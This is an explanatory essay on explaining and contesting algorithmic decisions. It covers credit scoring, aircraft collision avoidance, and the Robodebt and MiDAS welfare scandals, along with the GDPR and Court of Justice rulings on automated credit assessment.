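# Explanation and appeal for algorithmic decisions, and what becomes of these duties in safety-critical systems

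## What do explanation and contestation mean when a computer makes the decision?

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person, or an action in the world, that a computer system makes or largely determines. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, and employers use them to sift job applications. Airliners carry software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. For decisions about loans or jobs, laws in many places require the organisation responsible to explain the outcome and let the person contest it, which means arguing that it is wrong and seeking to have it reversed. Aircraft, cars and medical devices fall under different rules, which grew out of engineering and focus on showing that a system is safe before anyone relies on it.

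### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank wants to know whether she will repay, which nobody can observe in advance, so it works from recorded facts that tend to go together with repayment. Those facts are the input features. The model is the calculation that turns them into a prediction, and this bank's model is very short:

points = 2 × income in units of €10,000 − 3 × missed payments + 1 × years at the current address

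The applicant earns €30,000 a year, has one missed payment on file and has lived at her address for two years. That gives her a score of 6 − 3 + 2 = 5 points. The bank approves anyone who reaches the threshold of 8 points, so it refuses her.

The score estimates how likely the applicant is to repay, while the threshold reflects how much risk the bank has chosen to accept. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that accepting a risk means accepting some wrong decisions. A few applicants above the threshold will default, and a few below it would have repaid in full. If the bank lowered its threshold to 5, it would lend to this applicant without having learned anything new about her.

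Real scoring rules can look much like this one. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, now adds up points for twelve criteria on a scale from 100 to 999. It gives between 0 and 94 points for time at the current address, 264 for a record with no payment default, and 100 for a default that the person has only just settled. While a default is outstanding, SCHUFA calculates no score and tells the enquiring company that the default exists. Consumers were supposed to be able to follow this calculation from March 2026, but in September ntv's *Bericht* (2026) relayed findings that the bureau also uses scores they cannot see.

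The bank's rule is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation, so anyone can check the applicant's 5 points by hand. A large neural network is much harder to follow because it passes the features through many layers of nonlinear arithmetic. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes how developers of such "black boxes" use external methods to trace what happened. These methods produce post-hoc explanations, which are computed after the model has produced its output. Whether such an explanation can be trusted depends on the method as well as the model.

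### Four things the applicant might ask for

She might object to the system itself and ask why a bank should judge people by how long they have lived somewhere. That question concerns everyone the system scores, and the answer would be the same if the bank had approved her. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) calls what she is asking for a justification, meaning grounds for thinking that the model is reliable and fair and that it rests on legitimate considerations. Borrowers cannot test any of this themselves, so Huang and Grote put the burden of proof on the developers and the institutions that use the model, whose experts must produce the evidence through validation, audits and monitoring. The public is entitled to an assurance that the evidence exists and is good enough. SCHUFA says it uses its address criterion because people who have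 moved recently run a higher risk of payment difficulties. That reason partly justifies the criterion by supporting the claim that it is predictive, but it does not settle whether the criterion is fair to a tenant who moves often for work.

Asking for an explanation of her own result is a smaller request. "You scored 5 and needed 8, and you lost 3 points for the missed payment" is a local explanation, which says why the system gave one particular output. Publishing the formula would be a global explanation, which says how the system works in general. This rule is simple enough that she could work out the local explanation by putting her own numbers into the formula, but with a complex model she would need both.

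The bank could also give her a counterfactual explanation, which states what changed inputs would have changed the decision. With everything else unchanged, she would have reached exactly 8 points with an income of €45,000, with no missed payment, or with five years at her address. All three statements are accurate, but they are useful for quite different purposes, so it matters a good deal which one the bank sends.

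A clear explanation can leave a person as aggrieved as before. In a report on the SCHUFA score by vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, one consumer complained that a sudden drop in their score was neither transparent nor justified. A published table of points addresses the lack of transparency, but not whether the drop was justified.

Writers disagree about how broadly to use the word "justification". Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, adopts a distinction from earlier work and applies it to single decisions: an explanation describes how a decision was made, and a justification gives reasons that make it acceptable. Górski goes further and argues that a right to explanation in credit scoring protects borrowers only if it includes a legal justification along with the technical account. This has some merit, since the applicant may well want to hear why her own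 refusal was acceptable. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of how people think about challenging algorithmic decisions, notes that the decision maker and the person affected may differ on what counts as a useful justification. Huang and Grote's narrower usage is still more practical, because defending the system takes audits and statistics, while defending one refusal takes the applicant's file, and this evidence has to come from different people.

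Next she might ask what to do before she applies again. Recourse is what a person can do to get a different decision next time, taking the present one as correct. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) separates recourse from explanation with two questions a refused borrower could ask the lender, roughly "what led to my rejection?" and "how can I improve my chances?" The applicant could stay at her address for three more years, or find a way to earn €45,000. The missed payment offers her no recourse, because she cannot go back and pay on time.

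Acting on a counterfactual may not change the decision. Suppose she takes a job at €45,000 in another city. Her income now brings 9 points, but her years at the address fall to zero, so her score is 9 − 3 + 0 = 6. The bank refuses her again, although she did what the explanation seemed to recommend. As Huang and Grote describe, the general problem is that reading a counterfactual as advice assumes each feature can change while the others stay the same, which is rarely true in people's lives. Recourse also depends on the bank keeping the same rule until she reapplies.

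Finally, she might want this decision reversed. Suppose she never missed a payment, and a clerk entered another customer's debt in her file. On the correct facts she has 8 points and the bank should have approved her, so advice to wait three years would be irrelevant. Freiesleben and colleagues say that a person seeking recourse treats the decision as valid, while a person contesting it presumes it may be incorrect and looks for evidence to overturn it. The counterfactual about the missed payment was useless to her as advice, but it is now the most useful thing the bank could tell her, because it would lead her to the false entry.

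Correcting an error does not always change the result. Huang and Grote distinguish a triggering standard from an overturn standard. Evidence meets the first if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, and the second if it is enough to reverse the decision. Proof that the missed payment belongs to someone else meets both. Suppose instead that the payment record is accurate but the bank has understated her income, which is really €35,000. The bank ought to review the decision because of this mistake, but her corrected score is 7 − 3 + 2 = 6, so the refusal stands.

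She may also accept every entry in the file and still say that the bank has misjudged her. Perhaps she missed the payment during a long stay in hospital and has never been late otherwise. Freiesleben and colleagues count this as a ground for contesting the decision. The bank aims to lend to people who will repay, so evidence that she will repay is relevant to the decision even if the rule leaves it out. Such evidence is harder to get than a corrected bank statement.

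A decision or system is contestable if people can contest it in practice. Huang and Grote define contestability more narrowly, as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, and they treat suitable legal safeguards as a background condition. For the applicant, the background conditions matter as much as the information, because she needs to know what went wrong and also needs someone who will receive her objection and has the power to act on it.

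### Who is involved

The applicant is the affected person. The European Union's AI Act has terms for the organisations involved, and they are useful well beyond Europe. If a software company developed the scoring system and sold it to the bank, the company is the provider and the bank, which uses the system, is the deployer. Under the Act, whose text Górski quotes, an affected person who has a right to an explanation gets it from the deployer, and the provider is responsible for equipping the deployer to interpret the output. So the bank, which has to answer the applicant, may know the model less well than the company that built it, and can pass on only what the company has given it.

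A bank employee might check the score before the refusal goes out, or reconsider the refusal after the applicant complains. Either way, the employee is open to automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. The applicant also has more to find out, because the employee may misuse a sound score or correct a bad one. Huang and Grote observe that once a human has the final say, contesting the decision requires some understanding of how that human used the machine's recommendation.

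The regulator supervises banks and their systems in general, and usually does not decide whether one customer gets her loan. Its role is clearer under the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, quoted by Brandes, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and consequences may follow. Here the bank is the actor, and the forum can be a court, a regulator or, more awkwardly, a reviewer on the bank's own payroll. Any of them will need a record to work from because, as Brandes points out, nobody can contest a rule or an input that was never recorded.

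### A warning in the cockpit

TCAS II, a collision avoidance system that has been compulsory on certain commercial aircraft since 1993, tracks the position and altitude of nearby aircraft that have working transponders, the radio devices that report where an aircraft is. Wagner (2026) describes its two kinds of warning in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). A traffic advisory alerts the pilots to a possible threat, but they must not manoeuvre in response to it alone. A resolution advisory is an instruction to climb or descend, which pilots train to obey immediately.

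Like the bank's system, this one works from features, here positions and altitudes, but instead of a score it estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest. Slides by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, give thresholds of 20 to 48 seconds for a traffic advisory and 15 to 35 seconds for a resolution advisory, along with distance limits. This leaves pilots too little time to ask for reasons before they react.

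On 29 January 2025 an airliner approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with an Army helicopter. The collision killed all 64 people on the airplane and the helicopter's crew of three, according to the NTSB chairwoman's testimony to Congress (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). The airplane's pilots received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but no instruction to climb or descend, because the collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, does not issue one to a descending aircraft below 900 feet above the ground. That cut-off was a compromise to limit nuisance alerts, and Wagner concludes that the system "worked as designed".

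The 900-foot cut-off, much like the bank's 8 points, involves a trade-off between two kinds of error. A higher cut-off would spare pilots more false alarms near the runway but also withhold more instructions they might need. Engineers and regulators settled this trade-off long before that evening, and the passengers had no part in it and no reason to know it existed.

TCAS II is part of a safety-critical system, one whose failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage. The central document for such systems is often a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases back to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case's owners are meant to keep it up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of service. The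 UN's first regulation on fully driverless vehicles, adopted in June 2026, takes the same approach, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026).

In automated driving, the "stated environment" is called the operational design domain. It is the range of conditions in which developers have shown that a system works and in which it may operate. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) lists the usual elements from the industry standard, which are limits of environment, geography and time, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. A driverless taxi, for example, might be confined to one city and to dry weather. The 900-foot rule sets a comparable limit on TCAS II's instructions to manoeuvre.

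The roles in the loan example only partly fit the cockpit. The manufacturer resembles the provider and the airline the deployer. The pilot receives the output and acts on it, much like the human reviewer, but is trained to comply with a resolution advisory immediately. The passengers are affected persons who never see the warning. People living under the flight path are also affected. Unlike the loan applicant, they have no file with the airline, have asked it for nothing, and may not learn that their safety depended on a system's decision.

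Her four requests also change when lives are at stake. A passenger has good reason to ask for a justification of the system, but an explanation may come too late to help anyone on board, recourse only helps if there is a next time, and an appeal cannot undo a collision. Which of the duties owed to the applicant make sense for passengers and people on the ground, and what should replace the others?

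## Why should people be owed an explanation and a way to object?

Whether a passenger is owed the same explanation and way to object as the loan applicant depends on why the applicant is owed them. Philosophers and lawyers have given several reasons, and these lead to different duties. If the purpose is to let the applicant defend her own interests, the bank has to write to her. A competent inspector might be enough, without her knowing about it, if the purpose is only to keep the bank's errors down.

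### The arguments for the two duties

The simplest argument is that any system that decides thousands of cases will get some of them wrong, and the person affected often has the evidence of the mistake. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations to the US government, lists the ways these errors arise. The training data may be bad, or the software may encode the law incorrectly. A person's file may be inaccurate, or an official may misread an unclear recommendation. Even without these faults, a statistical tool has an expected rate of error. Landau and colleagues want agencies to count the objections they receive, because a high rate may point to a flaw in the system itself.

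On this argument, explanations and appeals are valuable only because they uncover errors, so audits that uncovered the same errors would do just as well. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that audits would do as well. A person may accept every fact in her file and still think the conclusion does not follow from them, but she cannot contest the reasoning until someone tells her what it was.

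A second argument is that people need explanations to look after their own interests. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model to evaluate its teachers. The city dismissed some of them partly because of their scores, and nobody could tell them how the model had reached those scores. Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people in this position lack "informed self-advocacy", the ability to pursue their interests within an institution and represent them to decision-makers. This includes having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfair treatment.

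Vredenburgh uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of rights to argue from this interest to a right. On this account, a right limits what decision-makers may do. It has to protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that the interest is weighty in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, where authority is unequal and knowledge of the rules and the relevant facts is spread across the organisation. Those in charge can abuse their power, and they do not fully know what the people affected want and value. Examples include a benefits agency and the credit market in a society where people need loans to get on. Someone who can't leave such an institution can get fair treatment from it only if she can learn its rules and correct its mistakes.

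Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that evidence of wrongdoing is enough and is easier to provide than an explanation. In 2012 and 2013, Behm applied for a series of service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw that the test might be discriminatory and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a parent with legal training and could have done nothing with the word "red" alone. They would need to know what the test was meant to measure and why the employers thought it mattered.

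Vredenburgh asks for the rule, the main reasons for it, and information about what people generally have to do to satisfy it. This is closer to a global explanation with a justification than to a local explanation of one score. Her demand is also easier to meet than it first sounds, since a bank can outline its lending rules without tracing every step of a calculation.

Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, doubt that self-advocacy can support a general right to an explanation. They focus on open-ended decisions, where the criteria have to be discovered along the way. Choosing the first head of a new department might be an example. They argue that a duty to give explanations that people can rely on and check independently would make these decisions less accurate. They think some organisations do owe full explanations, but on grounds of legality, fairness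 and trust. The objection seems right for the head of department, but it has much less force against a benefits agency, because the legislature has already written down who qualifies.

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that automated systems sometimes lead them to violate these duties. On this view, an applicant could complain that the bank failed to consider her properly even if she had no use for an explanation and never meant to appeal.

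When the state makes the decision, lawyers can draw on the older idea of due process, which broadly forbids the state to take away something a person is entitled to without notice and a fair hearing. Landau and colleagues cite US Supreme Court rulings that notice must give people a real opportunity to object (1950) and that a hearing must suit the capacities and circumstances of the people it is for (1970). In 2008 the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that automation disrupts these safeguards. Abiri (2026) recounts in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that Citron called for a "technological due process" suited to decisions and rules that officials have put into code.

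Due process in this wider sense requires that the person get a hearing. It also requires, as a matter of the rule of law, that the software apply the same rule as the statute and that somebody be able to check that it does. A programmer who misreads a statute in effect changes the law for everyone the system handles, including those who never ask for a hearing.

A different kind of argument comes from psychology. Abiri reports Tom Tyler's finding that people obey authorities largely because they regard the procedures as proper, not only because they like the results. People are more willing to accept even an unfavourable decision if the authority explains it clearly and in a way that signals neutrality, respect and a willingness to listen. An agency that wants cooperation therefore has a practical reason to explain its decisions. This is a weak moral argument on its own, because a soothing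 explanation might win as much acceptance as a true one. Abiri acknowledges this and uses "legitimacy" to mean that people believe power is rightful, whether or not it is.

The last argument is political, and its best-known defender is the philosopher Seth Lazar. Algorithmic systems create new forms of power over people and intensify existing ones. Power is compatible with individual liberty, equality and collective self-government only if it has proper authority and follows fair procedures. Those who authorise it must therefore be able to find out whether officials or companies are using it properly. Buijsman stresses, in his summary of Lazar, that this requirement holds even when the outcomes are good, just as a benevolent ruler must still be open to question. The explanation is for the public at large, not only for people who have applied for something.

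### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a largely automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reporting that he earned nothing. His annual income is A$26,000, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. The software therefore treats A$13,000 as undeclared income from his time on benefits and calculates a debt. As Vredenburgh notes, many people who claim welfare have seasonal or precarious work, so the assumption of even earnings was often wrong for the people the scheme targeted.

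When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. In July 2023, a Royal Commission found that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

An explanation could help people object, but it might not have stopped the harm. Vredenburgh uses the scheme to show how useful a general explanation can be. Once campaigners had publicised the averaging method, people could correct mistakes without knowing the details of their own debt notice. The man in the example would know to send in payslips showing when he had worked, but he would have to find them, possibly years later, and if he didn't respond, the averaged figure stood. Journalists and welfare groups were explaining the fault in public by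 early 2017, but the government continued the scheme for almost three more years.

Appeals did little better at first. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, decided in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department neither challenged his rulings nor applied them to anyone else, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Each successful appeal cancelled one debt and left the formula in use. Litigation in the Federal Court finally worked. In November 2019 the government conceded there that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had raised in this way against Deanna Amato, and it stopped relying on averaging alone the same month.

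A check before launch could have prevented all of it. The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had in fact advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this use of averaging did not fit the legislation, but officials went ahead anyway. The fault was easy to find, but the lawyers who found it had no power to stop the scheme, and the public did not know about their advice. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies notify the public before adopting such a system and consult the lawyers who handle appeals in that field. A welfare lawyer who saw the formula in 2014 would very likely have objected, and officials would have found that objection much harder to ignore than advice from their colleagues.

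### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Until 2015, the agency used it to accuse people of fraud and decide their cases without staff review.

The plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a lawsuit that a federal appeals court allowed to proceed in 2019, described how this worked. The software looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. In some cases it first spread a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's earnings. It then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether she had intentionally given false information. If she did not answer within ten days, the system recorded fraud. Many people never saw the questions because the agency had posted them to online accounts they no longer used. Claimants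 had to repay the disputed sum plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, which the state collected from their wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed its findings and by 2017 had concluded that about 85% of the roughly 40,000 fraud findings MiDAS made alone were wrong. Staff had played some part in about 22,600 other cases, and 44% of those findings were also wrong. Involving staff reduced the error rate, but not to a level that a court would accept in a fraud trial.

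Giving claimants a reason would have helped more in Michigan than in Australia, at least for those who received it. An honest claimant can immediately answer the statement "We have assumed that you earned the same amount every week", but a question about her intentions gives her nothing to dispute. A reason sent to an online account she no longer uses does not help her. Many people likewise had a legal right to appeal but could not use it, because they learned of the accusation only when the state seized their tax refund, after the deadline had passed. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court decided, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, that people whose right to due process the agency had violated could seek damages from the state, which compensated for the harm but did not prevent it.

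Testing would have prevented most of it. Landau and colleagues want agencies to try a system on real cases before using it, and with an error rate of 85%, a very small trial would have been enough. If investigators had checked 50 of the system's findings by hand, they would probably have found more than 40 of them wrong.

Both cases strongly support the argument from errors and the demand that software follow the law. The cases also suggest that a pre-launch check with the power to halt the project does more good than any number of explanatory letters. The duties to individuals still matter, because a pre-launch check assesses average performance. An agency could pass it with an error rate of 1%, and a person falsely accused of fraud would still have every reason to expect a hearing.

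### Are these duties a double standard?

A human loan officer cannot fully report what influenced her either. She may reject an applicant because she dislikes his manner, yet sincerely believe that his accounts were the reason. Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether people who demand transparency from algorithms are applying a double standard. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, similarly argue that defenders of the right demand more justification for some automated decisions than for comparable matters of science policy, without good grounds. Buijsman cites the bioethicist Alex London, who makes a related argument about medicine. Doctors have often used treatments that worked without knowing why, so London thinks it wrong to prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one where the underlying causes are poorly understood, since patients would be harmed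 by missed diagnoses.

Vredenburgh can accept most of the comparison. Her opening example, Kafka's *The Trial*, involves no computers, and she applies her argument to any institution that people cannot avoid, however it makes its decisions. Buijsman also replies that although human explanations are imperfect, other people can examine them and disagree. He suggests that we would hardly bother to give them in important matters if they didn't improve our decisions.

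Scale also matters. A prejudiced loan officer affects the customers of one branch, and they can try another. The averaging formula reached hundreds of thousands of people, all of whom had to deal with the same government. The objection does defeat the demand for an account of every operation inside a neural network, because nobody asks for an equivalent account of a loan officer's brain, but it doesn't weaken the demand for rules and reasons.

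### Can institutions supply what the right demands?

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that explanations would be valuable but argues that we mostly cannot have the ones we need. She imagines a lender that rejects a mortgage application and says the deciding factor was the lack of a long loan history. This is informative, but to judge the decision, the applicant also needs to know why loan history counts. It might be good evidence of responsible borrowing, or it might merely correlate with being rich, which is arguably a less fair basis.

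Taylor therefore sees three difficulties. With complex models, it may be impossible to identify the factors that determined a decision. An automated system also has no reasons of its own, and she compares asking it for them to asking a cloud why it rained. The institution that uses the system does have reasons, but uncovering them would require more scrutiny than anyone ever applied to bank managers or actuaries. She concludes that we should judge automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough reason to act, however the system works internally.

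Karlan and Kugelberg argue more broadly that, in most cases, the popular versions of a right to explanation are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a poor way of securing what people want from them. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

Buijsman's 2026 reply to these critics argues that even if only outcomes matter, the model's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure, because outcomes also depend on the people who use it. They may ignore a good system or trust a bad one, and without reasons they are poorly placed to tell the difference or to correct mistakes afterwards. He concedes that current methods cannot properly explain the most complex models, and that if an opaque system still produced better results despite these difficulties, the argument from outcomes would give no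 ground for rejecting it. The argument from self-advocacy would still provide a ground. He proposes requiring an explanation of the decision rather than of the model. An official might use an opaque system for support and still reach a verdict that she can explain without mentioning it. On that view, institutions should avoid systems that in effect deliver the verdict and leave a person to approve it.

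This seems a better answer to Taylor's first two difficulties than insisting that the model can be explained. A lender can say why it counts loan history, whether or not the software "has" a reason. If the lender keeps its reasons secret, legislation can change that. Taylor's remaining difficulty is the burden of so much scrutiny, but she herself says that being demanding does not make a reform wrong. Vredenburgh would make the standard of explanation depend on the stakes. Where an institution distributes serious harms or takes away entitlements, she would forbid procedures so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply with the rules. She would accept rougher explanations where it distributes benefits.

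Robodebt and MiDAS pose difficulties for both sides. Neither agency could have claimed that its method was too complex to explain, since averaging is just division. But anyone who had studied the outcomes could have found the faults without any personal explanations, as Taylor and Karlan and Kugelberg would predict. Outcome statistics are much less useful to the loan applicant from earlier, who has another customer's debt in her file. One wrong entry among thousands leaves no visible pattern, and she is the person most likely to spot it. The case against the right depends heavily on whether such errors are rare, which is an empirical question.

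### Would experts protect people better?

Grote and Paulo argued in 2025 that even if institutions supplied explanations, laypeople could not make real use of them, because reading one correctly takes both statistical training and knowledge of the field. Under their proposal, as Huang and Grote describe it, independent bodies would establish that a model is safe, roughly as they do for medicines. The public would rely on that assurance, as most people do when they take a medicine without having read the trial.

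*Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) describes a study in which developers explained a medical system to patients and nurses, under a policy that required the explanations to be clear. The researchers judged almost all of the explanations likely to be incomprehensible to their readers. Very often the text read like documentation for machine-learning experts, and 22% of the explanations for patients relied on unexplained medical terms such as "microaneurysms". Edwards and Veale had already warned in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to information gives people the illusion of a remedy. They observed that individual rights in privacy law had long placed unreasonable burdens on ordinary people, and wanted more attention paid to impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on users' behalf.

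Thomas Grote co-wrote the case for expert assurance, but in a 2026 reply he and Huang object that it, like Taylor's turn to outcomes, leaves out the individual's agency. They would give people caseworkers who know the law, the statistics and the field. Vredenburgh had made much the same proposal, and she illustrates the need with an Indiana pilot that automated welfare eligibility decisions. Claimants received denials for "failure to cooperate". Before the pilot, they could have called a caseworker and learned which signature was missing, but now, as a state senator complained, they had nobody to call.

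Caseworkers cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost a right to explanation can justify. Their position is still more convincing, because expert assurance fails when a government disregards the experts' advice, as happened in Robodebt. If people can object, with help, their objections can provide another way for the experts' warnings to reach a court or a newspaper. Medicines regulation doesn't rely on trust alone either, since patients and doctors report side effects after the regulator has approved a drug.

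### Which arguments need a person with a claim?

Parts of Vredenburgh's argument concern a person's ability to plan her own life around a rule and to complain about a decision, so they apply only where someone can say that the decision was about her. The right to a hearing has the same limit, because an agency has to know whom to notify. The same is true of the duties of consideration that Grant and colleagues defend, because a decision-maker owes them to the people it is deciding about.

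The argument from errors has no such condition. An affected person is one good source of corrections, but a tester, an auditor or a rival engineer can supply them too. A lawyer can also compare the software with the statute before anyone has been refused, as the Australian government's lawyers did before Robodebt issued any debt notices. Lazar's argument that power must be accountable to the public applies to everyone who lives under a system, including people it has never singled out.

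Two of the arguments apply both to individuals who receive a decision and to the wider public. Tyler's finding is partly about those individuals, but Abiri extends it to whole publics that judge whether an institution deserves its authority. Vredenburgh's idea of self-advocacy includes a say in making the rules, which people can exercise before there are any decisions to contest. Her example is the procedure by which US agencies publish a proposed rule with their reasons and invite comments. Anyone may respond without showing that the rule will ever apply to them.

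## What does the law require when a machine decides about a person?

Laws that grant an explanation or an appeal usually grant it only to the person the decision is about. The most influential of these laws is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It covers almost any organisation that uses information about identifiable people, from banks to benefits agencies, although a separate directive covers police and prosecutors. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller, and the person the data describes is the data subject.

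### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes using personal data and without real human involvement, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so Article 22 protects the loan applicant described earlier if the bank's software refused her by itself.

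Organisations have the most room to argue about human involvement. If a bank employee read the applicant's file, weighed the score against other evidence and could have approved the loan, Article 22 does not apply. It still applies if the employee simply confirms every refusal. The EU's data protection authorities advised in 2018 that the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

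Article 22 allows three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

If the bank relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Expressing her point of view may be her only way to get the bank to consider facts that its formula leaves out, such as a stay in hospital that made her miss a payment. The bank normally has a month to tell her what it has done about her request, and can take two more months if the request is complex. Article 22 does not specify how senior the reviewer must be, what evidence is enough to reverse a refusal, or whether the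 decision stays in effect during the review.

A welfare agency will usually rely on a statute instead. The GDPR then requires the statute to contain suitable safeguards, but lets legislators choose them. If an EU country had run a scheme like Robodebt, the people it pursued would have depended heavily on the safeguards their parliament had written into the statute and on ordinary administrative law.

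People also need information to contest a decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone can ask a controller whether it makes automated decisions of this kind about her. If it does, it must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell her the significance and expected consequences of those decisions for her. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to provide the same information, without being asked, when they obtain the data.

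### The dispute over a right to explanation

For several years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR entitled people to an explanation of decisions made about them. In 2016 the researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that it would create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it contained no such right, because an "explanation of the decision reached" appears only in the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties by itself. The European Parliament had wanted to include a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it out.

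Wachter and her colleagues also argued from timing. Articles 13 and 14 use the same words as Article 15, yet they apply when an organisation obtains the data, before there is a decision to explain. On this reading, "the logic involved" could only mean how the system works in general, so the applicant would get a global explanation but no local one.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered, also in 2017, that information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that people need it to exercise their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. A general description of credit scoring would not help someone whose file contains another customer's debt. Theirs was the stronger argument, because a right to contest is of little use to people who cannot find out what to contest. The law's wording still left room for doubt until the Court of Justice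 of the EU, whose interpretations bind national courts, took up two cases about credit scores.

### Who makes the decision when a bank buys a score?

In the first case, a lender in Germany refused someone a loan after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA, the credit bureau. When the applicant asked about the score, SCHUFA disclosed it and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because it only supplied information to the lender.

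If the Court had accepted this, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from either company, because the lender that made the decision could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, claimed to have decided nothing. In December 2023 the Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

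According to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), lawyers had thought that Article 22 covered only decisions automated from start to finish, but after the ruling it also covers a fully automated step that plays a determining role in the outcome. The bank cannot avoid the rules by having an employee sign a refusal that the score had in effect already decided.

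Under the ruling, a score counts as a decision only if whoever uses it draws strongly on it. A bank that refuses nearly everyone below a certain score clearly does, but a bank that considers the score alongside other factors may not. AlgoSoc observes that many public bodies use an algorithm to pick out people suspected of fraud, whom officials then investigate. This combination of algorithm and human investigation often falls outside Article 22, although being picked out can matter a great deal to the person investigated.

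### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The second case began in Austria, where a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least by failing to explain adequately why it could not do so.

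The customer had won, but it was still unclear what the company had to hand over. The Austrian court dealing with enforcement asked the Court of Justice of the EU, which answered on 27 February 2025. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the judgment, explains that a controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". The description must let the person understand which of her personal data the system used and how. She must be able to understand and challenge the decision.

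This settles the main point of the earlier dispute, because a customer cannot learn what happened to her own data from a general account of credit scoring. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. It also held that sending the algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise or intelligible.

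The loan applicant's bank could meet this standard with a short letter. The bank might tell her that it used her income of €30,000, one missed payment and two years at her address, that the missed payment lowered her score by three points, and that without it she would have been approved. If the missed payment was another customer's, she would see the error immediately. The bank would probably not have to defend its decision to count years at an address, because the Court required an explanation of how the system used the applicant's data, not a justification of the system.

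The judgment contains no exemption for models that are hard to explain. A company that uses a large neural network owes the customer the same explanation as a company that adds up three numbers, although an accurate one will be harder to produce.

The Dun & Bradstreet case also raised the question of trade secrets. If a credit bureau believes that the weight it gives to a person's address is a trade secret, the Court says it must show that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then balances the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

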